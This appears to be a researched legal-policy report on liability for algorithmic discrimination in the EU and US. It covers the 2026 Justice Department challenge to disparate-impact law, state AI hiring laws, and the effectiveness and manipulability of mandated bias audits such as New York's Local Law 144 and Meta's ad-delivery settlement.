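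Individual testers may find it harder to bring a case in the EU than in the United States. In *Kratzer* (2016), a German lawyer applied for a trainee post at an insurance company, allegedly so that he could claim compensation when it rejected him. The court held that EU employment equality law does not protect someone who applies only for that purpose, because such a person is not seeking a job. Coleman would have had trouble under that rule because she didn't want a flat. The judgment concerned an individual's claim for compensation, so it doesn't prevent an equality body from using test results as evidence.

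### Burden of proof and refusals to disclose

In *Feryn*, the director's statement was enough to shift the burden of proof to the company, which then had to show that its actual hiring didn't match his words. Similarly, a claimant with evidence of a suspicious disparity in an AI system's decisions could require the deployer to show how the system made them.

Shifting the burden helps only claimants who already have some facts, and an employer's refusal to provide information may not be enough. Galina Meister, a Russian-born systems engineer in her forties, applied twice to a German software company. Her qualifications matched the advertisement, but the company rejected her both times without an interview and wouldn't say whom it had hired. The Court of Justice held that such a refusal can count against an employer and told the German courts to consider it together with the other facts, including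 her qualifications. She still lost in Germany's Federal Labour Court in 2013.

Claimants may also have a right to a ruling. In *Braathens* (2021), a Swedish airline offered to pay a passenger who said he had been singled out for a security check because of his appearance, but it would not admit discrimination. Under Swedish procedure, the offer ended the case without a ruling on discrimination. The Court of Justice held that a claimant must still be able to have a court decide whether discrimination occurred.

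### Organisations acting for others in Europe

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to bring data protection complaints and lawsuits for them. Countries may also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. In 2022, in a case that German consumer groups had brought against Meta, the Court of Justice confirmed that an organisation acting without authorisation doesn't have to identify a particular person whose rights the company breached.

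An organisation that uses Article 80 without authorisation from the people affected doesn't have to find a victim who knows that an algorithm assessed her. But its claim has to be about personal data, for example that a company gave no meaningful explanation of an automated decision, and it can't seek compensation for those people. Data protection and discrimination law sometimes overlap, as they did in the Dutch student-grant case.

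Two directives adopted in May 2024 strengthen national equality bodies. Directive 2024/1499 mainly covers race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and Directive 2024/1500 covers sex discrimination at work. Countries had until 19 June 2026 to put them into national law. Equality bodies must have enough staff and money to do their work, and the preambles mention the technical skills needed to assess automated systems. The bodies must also be able to investigate suspected discrimination and submit observations to courts.

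The directives require each country to give an equality body at least one of three further powers, but let the country choose which: to sue on behalf of victims, to join a victim's case in support, or to sue in its own name in the public interest. Only the last would let the body bring a case like *Feryn* over an algorithm whose victims don't know it rejected them.

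## Can anyone be held liable for unequal outcomes without intent?

In the United States, employers can be held liable for unequal outcomes they did not intend. Title VII still lets a rejected applicant sue over a neutral hiring practice that has a disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never struck down that part of the statute. But several federal agencies have given up such claims, and the Justice Department now argues that the Constitution leaves little room for them. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, set out this view on 9 June 2026 at the request of EEOC chair Andrea Lucas.

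The argument has three premises:

1. Liability for effects pushes employers to make decisions by race, because balancing the numbers is the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit.
2. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and also to pressure private employers into doing so.
3. Where a statute's text allows, courts should read it in a way that keeps it constitutional. They should therefore read Title VII to reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

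### Whether the law pushes employers to hire by race

Suppose a screening test selects group B at 60% of group A's rate, and a study of whether the test predicts performance would cost $200,000. The employer could avoid that expense by quietly passing a few more people from group B, which costs nothing and leaves no record. The office adds that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so almost every employer faces this temptation.

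Under Title VII, though, the employer can instead show that the test is job-related, find a better one or drop it. Balancing the numbers is itself illegal. The statute bars race-adjusted scores and expressly imposes no duty to give preferential treatment because of a statistical imbalance. An employer that adopts a quota to avoid one possible lawsuit risks another that it would probably lose. The office cites no figures on how often employers adopt quotas anyway, although those adopted quietly would be hard to count.

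A deeper disagreement concerns what counts as a racial decision. The office thinks that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer discriminates if it drops a useless variable from a model because an audit showed that the variable excluded Black applicants. The office cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting districts, and a 2024 dissent by Justice Alito in support. The Court was more permissive in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), which confirmed disparate-impact liability in housing. It wrote that "mere awareness of race" does not doom a housing authority's effort to solve a problem with race-neutral tools.

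### Whether the Constitution forbids it

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids only purposeful discrimination. It left wider liability for discriminatory effects to legislatures, which suggests that it did not consider such liability unconstitutional. *Ricci v. DeStefano* later left open whether such liability is constitutional, and Justice Scalia alone pressed the question.

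The office relies on a warning in *Inclusive Communities* that "serious constitutional questions" might arise if a statistical disparity alone created liability. Under Title VII, an employer with a disparity still wins if it can justify the practice and the claimant can't show a better one. The office replies that the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on employee selection, issued in 1978, make justification so burdensome that a disparity alone creates liability in practice. The guidelines list 34 "essential" items for documenting one kind of validation study, 19 for another and 25 for a third. This is a fair criticism of the guidelines but a weak one of the statute, which doesn't mention validation studies.

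Disparate-impact law also protects everyone. The office itself says that white and male applicants can bring these claims. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), by former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows, defends the law as a protection for qualified workers of all backgrounds. A rule that lets anyone challenge an arbitrary test is harder to describe as a racial preference.

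Still, this premise could well persuade the current Supreme Court. In *Callais*, the majority read the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only where circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination, even though Congress had amended the act to cover discriminatory results. The office wants courts to read Title VII the same way.

### Whether the statute can bear the narrower reading

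A court can interpret a statute to avoid a constitutional problem only if the text allows that reading. The office describes the voting law's terms as vague. Title VII's terms are much less vague, because in 1991 Congress specified what each side must prove in a disparate-impact case and did not include intent.

Another part of the 1991 act is even harder to reconcile with the office's reading. It allows compensatory and punitive damages for "unlawful intentional discrimination" and expressly excludes practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact. Congress evidently saw the two as different wrongs. If disparate impact claims were only a way to uncover hidden intent, it would make little sense to deny damages to the plaintiffs who win them.

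*Griggs* is a problem for the office too, because the workers won even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose. The office answers that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its workforce and imposed new tests on the day Title VII took effect. That suspicion is reasonable, but the Supreme Court didn't base its decision on it. The Court wrote that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

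Former Justice Department lawyers made similar points in comments to JURIST, reported in *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*. Stacey Young said that demanding proof of intent in all civil rights cases contradicts Supreme Court case law. Regan Rush complained that the office recognises discrimination only where somebody confesses to it. Rush overstates the point, because the office would still let claimants use statistics as evidence of intent.

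That concession may not help much with AI systems. A manager who rejects Black applicants may be hiding a motive, but a model trained on past ratings can produce the same result without anyone at the company wanting it or knowing about it.

### The three corrections

The office would change each step of a Title VII claim.

| Step | The statute | The office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | The claimant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity, or treats an inseparable process as one practice | The complaint must already contain facts that plausibly show causation by a specific practice |
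| Business necessity | The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity | Any rational link to a valid business purpose is enough |
| Alternatives | The claimant identifies an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt | The alternative must work equally well, including on cost, and the employer wins if that is reasonably debatable |

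The causation rule is the least controversial, because courts already require much of it. But the office doesn't mention the statutory exception for processes that can't be separated into parts. Applicants would need that exception most when they must identify the responsible software before discovery and only the employer knows what it used.

The rule on business necessity is the weakest of the three. The office presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job-related, yet these are the two requirements that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. Duke Power believed that they would improve its workforce generally, which is surely a rational purpose, so it would probably have won under the office's reading. That reading is hard to defend, because Congress declared in 1991 that it was codifying the concepts of business necessity and job-relatedness from *Griggs*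 and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. The office cites *Inclusive Communities* for its more lenient test, but that case interpreted a housing law that doesn't contain Title VII's phrase "for the position in question".

The choice of test would decide many cases about algorithms. Suppose a skills-matching tool causes a racial disparity, and its labels barely predict performance. An employer would struggle to justify the disparity under the traditional test, but might succeed under the office's test because matching skills to a job posting sounds sensible.

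The office quotes *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective when a court takes its cost into account. But Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*. The office can point to similar language from 1988, but only four justices joined it.

If the employer won whenever an alternative's performance was debatable, it would be almost impossible for claimants to win cases about predictive models. Any difference within a test's margin of error is debatable, and so is any forecast of how a model will perform next year. Upstart, a lender that volunteered for an outside review, could not agree with its reviewers on how much accuracy a fairer model could lose.

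### *Ricci* and the risk of acting on an audit

The office's best example of an employer in a difficult position is New Haven, the city in *Ricci*. On its 2003 exam for fire lieutenants, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate scored high enough for an immediate promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city threw out the results of both the lieutenant and captain exams, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

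The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. It accepted that the pass rates were enough for the first step of a disparate-impact claim, but held that they didn't justify discarding the results. To do that, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a case, either because the exams were not job-related or because it had refused an equally valid alternative. The city had no strong evidence of either. The company that wrote the exams had interviewed firefighters and observed them at work.

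New Haven could have kept the results and defended them. The Court said its ruling should protect the city if Black firefighters sued later. But a federal appeals court let one of them go ahead with such a suit in 2011, so the office has a point about employers facing claims from both sides.

What an employer may do with an audit depends on whose results it changes, and when.

| Action after an audit finds a racial disparity | Legal risk |
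|---|---|
| Calculate the rates and investigate the cause | Low, since nobody's result changes |
| Replace the model before the next round, with one cut-off for everyone | Probably low under *Ricci*, but high if courts adopt the office's view of motive |
| Cancel the results of people who have already passed | High without strong evidence that the test is unlawful |
| Add points or lower the cut-off for one racial group | Illegal under the 1991 act |

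Legal scholars have defended the distinction between cancelling results and improving a future test. Richard Primus, in *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010), suggests reading *Ricci* as a case about visible victims, since New Haven's decision hurt identifiable people who had studied for an exam and passed it. Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many ways of removing bias from a model are not disparate treatment. A developer always chooses among several models, and no applicant is entitled to the one that favours them.

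The office objects that the federal guidelines force employers to measure outcomes, though it does not claim that measuring them is illegal. It argues that an employer can't know whether it must validate a test until it has compared groups, and that this brings race into nearly every hiring decision. The office is treating knowledge of a disparity as if it were a decision about an applicant. An employer that compares groups and then finds a bug in its software has helped everyone the bug affected, including people in the majority group.

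However, acting on an audit's results has become riskier for employers. Under the EEOC's 1979 guidelines, an employer could respond to an audit with race-conscious measures and, if sued, cite its good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defence. The EEOC withdrew them effective 6 July 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that this defence is no longer available.

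### What federal agencies have changed

The June opinion continued a campaign that began in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Later that year, the EEOC told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact.

| Area | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded programmes | The Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules | Published 10 December 2025 |
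| Housing | The housing department (HUD) proposed to remove its disparate-impact rules | Proposed 14 January 2026 |
| Credit | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B | In force since 21 July 2026, under challenge in court |
| Federal hiring | The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Uniform Guidelines | In force since 31 July 2026 as an interim rule |
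| Private hiring | The EEOC planned to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines | Final rule scheduled for November 2026, effective January 2027 |

Title VI forbids discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, such as universities, hospitals and many police forces. In 2001, the Supreme Court ended private lawsuits under Title VI's disparate-impact rules in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, so only agencies could enforce them. The Justice Department's repeal therefore removes the last federal means of bringing disparate-impact claims against the programmes it funds. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

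The change matters less in housing. HUD's 2013 rule sets out how courts should divide the burden of proof. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, still described the repeal as a proposal in late April. Even a final repeal would leave *Inclusive Communities* in place, so a case like the one against SafeRent could still go ahead. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) advises landlords to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects.

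Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent its withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review. Withdrawing them could hurt employers. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the guidelines gave employers an officially approved way to prove business necessity, while the liability comes from the statute and will remain. Courts may keep using the same validation principles. OPM, the federal personnel office, still requires its own hiring tests to be job-related and professionally developed.

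A separate EEOC proposal, which may matter more to auditors, would end the duty to keep records that allow someone to analyse selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Together with the end of the annual EEO-1 workforce reports, this would leave less evidence for anyone checking a hiring system later.

In October 2026 the EEOC also voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The Federal Trade Commission, which brought the Rite Aid case, has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

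### The lawsuit over the credit rule

Under the new Regulation B, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. A neutral criterion is still illegal if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy with the intention of favouring or harming a protected group, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. This ban would not cover a proxy that a model found by itself, unless someone could show that the lender kept it in order to favour or harm the group.

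Two non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, have sued to overturn the rule. The companies help lenders find bias in their models and would presumably lose business without disparate-impact liability. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs' main argument is that the credit act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, the same phrase the Supreme Court used in *Griggs* when it interpreted Title VII.

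That point is weaker than the plaintiffs' argument from the credit act's history, because the phrase comes from the Court's explanation and not from the part of Title VII it was applying. The Supreme Court has since traced disparate-impact liability to statutory language about practices that "otherwise adversely affect" people, and the credit act has no such language. On the history, the plaintiffs say that Congress deleted draft wording that would have suggested the act covered only intentional discrimination, and later twice rejected attempts to narrow the act in that way.

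The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule applies while Judge Beryl Howell considers the case. Both sides have agreed to seek a ruling without a trial. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the lower courts to side with the plaintiffs if they reach the question, but thinks the Supreme Court would be much less receptive. It suspects the government wanted a lawsuit that would take the issue there.

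### What claimants can still use

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the June opinion binds only the EEOC, not judges, and that a worker whose charge the agency closes can still go to court. In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects employers to repeat the office's arguments in court. Until a higher court accepts them, *Griggs* and the 1991 act remain the law. But private claimants have to pay for their own experts, and they can't recover compensatory or punitive damages for disparate impact, only remedies such as lost wages and an order to change the practice.

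Age claims are mostly outside the dispute. The office says in a footnote that age doesn't raise the same constitutional problem as race, and it leaves the Age Discrimination in Employment Act alone. So far, the only group a court has allowed to sue Workday together is applicants aged 40 and over.

Claimants can also allege disparate treatment. The office accepts that a statistical disparity can support a claim that an employer has a pattern or practice of intentional discrimination. In *Hazelwood*, the Supreme Court said that a gross disparity alone may sometimes establish such a claim at the first stage. A paired test showing that a tool lowers scores for Black-sounding names would be stronger evidence.

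Ignoring an audit does not by itself prove intent. Under *Feeney*, a 1979 case about a hiring preference for military veterans, a decision-maker must have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. But if an employer reads an alarming audit, rejects a free fix and keeps using the system, a jury could consider that as evidence of intent. Some employers may therefore decide that it is safer not to audit.

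### State law

State legislatures can impose liability that federal agencies no longer enforce. Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something the statute forbids.

- **California** has rules, in force since October 2025, that apply its employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the related data for four years, and courts may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias.
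- **Illinois** has since January 2026 barred employers from using AI that "has the effect of" subjecting workers to discrimination, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The new wording contains no business-necessity defence, so courts may have to decide whether one applies.
- **New Jersey** adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, covering employment, housing and lending, among other areas. They expressly address automated tools.
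- **Colorado** is the least settled. Its 2024 AI Act told developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and then reopened the law before that date arrived.

State disparate-impact laws may face a federal challenge. Executive Order 14281 told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides them or whether they are unconstitutional. If the Supreme Court accepted that liability for unequal outcomes amounts to government pressure to discriminate, that reasoning would threaten state laws as much as Title VII, because the Constitution's equal protection guarantee also binds the states.

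### The European Union

The EU has no comparable dispute, because indirect discrimination is settled law there. In *CHEZ*, the case about the electricity meters, the Court of Justice required no proof of an ethnic motive. The rule is written into the equality directives. Every member state must agree to change the race directive, so a new government or Commission can't withdraw the rule the way a US agency can withdraw a guideline.

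European courts share the American concern about decisions based on group membership. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically gave women preference over equally qualified men in departments where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because that rule required employers to consider each candidate individually and let them choose the man for reasons specific to him. The court limited what employers may do to correct an imbalance but kept employers liable for practices that cause one.

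## Do legally required audits find discrimination?

Legally required audits have found many disparities, but they have rarely established that a system discriminates. New York City requires employers to publish audits of some hiring software. A 2022 settlement required Meta to measure and change who sees housing advertisements. The EU's AI Act will require companies to monitor high-risk systems after release, starting no earlier than December 2027 for systems used in hiring or credit.

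### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

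The city's rules narrow the law to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight is exempt, even if the score often determines the decision. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Few employers use the median as their cut-off, so this measure can hide a disparity. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-curve scores, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of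 the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 14% of applicants, the ratio is 0.73.

The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require an employer to stop using a tool that has a low one. Applicants can still sue under ordinary discrimination law. The law uses the race and sex categories from the federal EEO-1 form, which the EEOC has voted to abolish, so the city may have to write its own categories.

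### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for these summaries because the city kept no public list (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The others may not have broken the law, since some could have decided that it didn't cover their tools.

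Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. Low ratios are less common than the 53% suggests, because one audit can report more than a dozen ratios. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 individual ratios were above 0.8. If each ratio independently has a 4% chance of being low, an audit with 20 ratios has a 56% chance of including at least one low ratio.

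Some groups are also very small. In the city's published example of the calculation, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios that depend on one or two people, but it also means that a tool could reject everyone in an excluded group without the audit showing a low ratio.

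Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. In the city's example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84, but the race or sex of another 250 applicants is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all.

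Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Employers can also share an audit that pools their data. An employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own records, but the rules set no minimum share, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rules allow this, but readers can learn little about any one employer from the pooled figures, since each may use a different cut-off.

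If there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, as happened in 16% of the reports. At least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores. Such scores are about equal across groups whatever the tool does, so the audit couldn't have detected bias.

### Enforcement in New York

The city agency responsible for the law, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, did little to correct these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The agency had found one instance of non-compliance in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential instances in the same audits.

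The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Even perfect enforcement would only ensure that employers audited their tools and published the results. The agency doesn't have to decide whether a tool discriminates, which is a job for courts and the city's human rights commission.

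The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $546,000. But Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in mid-2025. An employer might reasonably have worried less about a fine than about publishing a bad ratio, which a rejected applicant could cite in a lawsuit.

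### How Meta's system works

Meta's settlement with the US government went further than New York's law by requiring a particular result. The government accused Meta of using protected characteristics in the algorithms that chose who saw housing advertisements (Justice Department case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*). Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

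For each housing advertisement, the system starts with the eligible audience. This means everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It calculates each group's share of all the advertisements that these people saw, then compares it with the group's share of views of the housing advertisement:

variance = ½ × the sum of the differences between each group's two shares, ignoring minus signs

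Suppose women account for 55% of the eligible audience's views but 70% of the views of a housing advertisement. The variance is then 15%, the share of the advertisement's views that Meta would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The system shifts views by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid in the auction for each user. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race with BISG, the method based on surnames and addresses.

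The settlement doesn't require every advertisement to have a low variance. It sets the percentage that must stay under each limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, gives these results for advertisements with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024:

| Groups compared | Variance limit | Required share of advertisements | Actual share |
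|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse had also found that Meta met its targets in each of the four earlier periods, starting in January 2023. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, but this offers limited reassurance because Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data. The results changed with the minimum BISG probability Meta required to assign someone to a racial group, but Guidehouse accepted Meta's 50% threshold as standard practice.

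### An outside test of the system

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Guidehouse ran no advertisements of its own. The researchers bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as golf, hair care, insurance and university courses, and labelled one of each pair as housing to switch on Meta's mitigation system. They used half the pairs to measure race and half to measure sex.

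Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the advertisements that had the system on. This partly guarantees that those advertisements show lower variance. But the system also brought the audiences of advertisements about golf and about a hair product associated with Black women to a similar racial mix, so it clearly had an effect.

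Alongside the improvement, advertisements with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more to reach each person. In four of six tests with the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. The settlement allows this because it measures variance by the number of views rather than the number of people reached. If the eligible audience's views are evenly split between men and women, an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero by sex.

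Meta could also meet the targets while leaving most views unchanged. The targets allow up to 19% of the larger advertisements to exceed the 10% limit for race, and these could be the advertisements with the most views. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues have no evidence that Meta exempts its biggest advertisers, but they recommend that the reviewer check.

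Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, objects that the system's targets depend on past delivery. If Meta generally shows women fewer advertisements than men, the target for housing advertisements will also be lower for women. She also notes that the system covers only race and sex, though housing law also protects other groups, such as disabled people.

The test also suggests that the system did much less for job and credit advertisements, where Meta had no binding target, than for housing, where it had a legal duty. Meta extended the system to job and credit advertisements voluntarily, a plan it announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). When the researchers labelled the hair product as housing, about 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below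 the 60% to 65% without the system. The test covered only one product, shown to three audiences.

The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has to prove that it meets the targets. Public reporting seems to have stopped earlier. In December 2025, the newest report listed on the department's case page was from December 2024, although three more would have been due by then on the previous schedule.

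### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes the provider, usually the vendor that built the system, responsible for most of the monitoring. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Deployers must monitor how the system works and pass relevant information to the provider. If a deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority.

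Providers must also report serious incidents to that authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a vendor that discovers its hiring tool unlawfully rejects women may have to report itself. But the vendor has to discover the problem first, and the act doesn't require anyone to calculate selection rates regularly. The deployer usually holds the data on hiring decisions. Providers of hiring and credit systems also assess their own compliance before release, without an outside auditor.

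Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a vendor with an old product may be able to avoid this kind of monitoring for years. Because of the delay, there is no evidence yet on whether such monitoring finds discrimination.

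### How a company can make a system look fair

All these arrangements depend on data from the company being audited, which may choose its data to get a good result. Suppose a company has records on 50,000 applicants from each of two groups and selected 50% of group A and 35% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. An auditor asks for a sample of 500 people from each group. A typical random sample would include about 250 selected applicants from group A and 175 from group B. If the company instead sends a sample with 238 and 191, the ratio rises to 0.80.

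Every record in that sample is real, so checking individual cases wouldn't reveal the trick. The gap between the groups has shrunk from 15 points to about 9, but that is only 1.8 standard deviations from what a random sample would show. A regulator using the usual 5% test would accept the change as chance. With samples of 2,500 from each group, the same change would be about four standard deviations, which the same test would detect.

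*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies more sophisticated versions of this manipulation. It looks for the smallest change to a dataset that would raise its impact ratio to a required level, and uses several standard datasets to examine when statistical tests detect such changes. Some manipulated samples can escape detection, depending on the data, the sample size and the test.

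One proposed defence against a manipulated sample is to let a supervisory authority compare it with the company's full records. The authority draws many random samples of the same size and measures how much they normally differ from the full data. If the company's sample differs more than almost all of them, it is suspect. Using several measures of difference makes cheating harder, because a sample built to pass one test may fail another. Since the authority can see all the records, it could more simply calculate the impact ratio itself, or at least choose the auditor's sample. None of these checks helps if the company has altered or deleted some of the records.

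A company can get a flattering result without cheating. In New York, some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, so a problem that began later would not have shown up. Companies can also choose which employers' data to pool.

### Independence, access and sanctions

| | New York City | Meta settlement | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | An outside auditor | Meta, with a reviewer that it proposed and pays | The provider, with information from deployers |
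| What outsiders can see | Data supplied by the employer or vendor | Totals for each housing advertisement | Authorities can demand documents and datasets |
| Required result | None | A set share of advertisements under each limit | No fixed ratio, but providers must correct systems that break the act |
| Sanctions | Up to $1,500 per violation, with each day counted separately | Court enforcement | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most companies |

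New York has the strictest rules on independence. An auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, work for the vendor or employer during the audit, or have a significant financial interest in either. But independence is of limited use if the auditor has to accept whatever data they are given. Under the AI Act, companies monitor themselves, but authorities will have much stronger powers to inspect the evidence. The Meta settlement gave its reviewer the least access, yet it is the only one of these arrangements known to have changed how a system treats people, probably because Meta had to reach a court-enforceable target.

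### The case for and against mandatory audits

The main argument for requiring audits is that companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Requiring companies to publish the audits also helps outsiders, even when the audits are poor. Gerchick and colleagues could spot the random scores and the duplicated results only because employers had to put their reports online.

Critics worry that a weak audit is worse than none because it reassures people without good reason. One auditor in New York declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published case of it failing a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but a table of impact ratios cannot establish that.

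Mandatory audits can also encourage avoidance. An employer can escape New York's law by giving the score slightly less weight, at least on paper.

These criticisms are convincing when the law requires only a calculation, but weaker when somebody checks the audit. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep every audit in a public archive. They also recommend that auditors get more access to the system, and that reports identify the software version, show disparities across the whole range of scores and give a range of ratios that allows for missing data. Most of this would cost little compared with the hiring software, but the agency couldn't route its own complaint calls and would need more staff and expertise.
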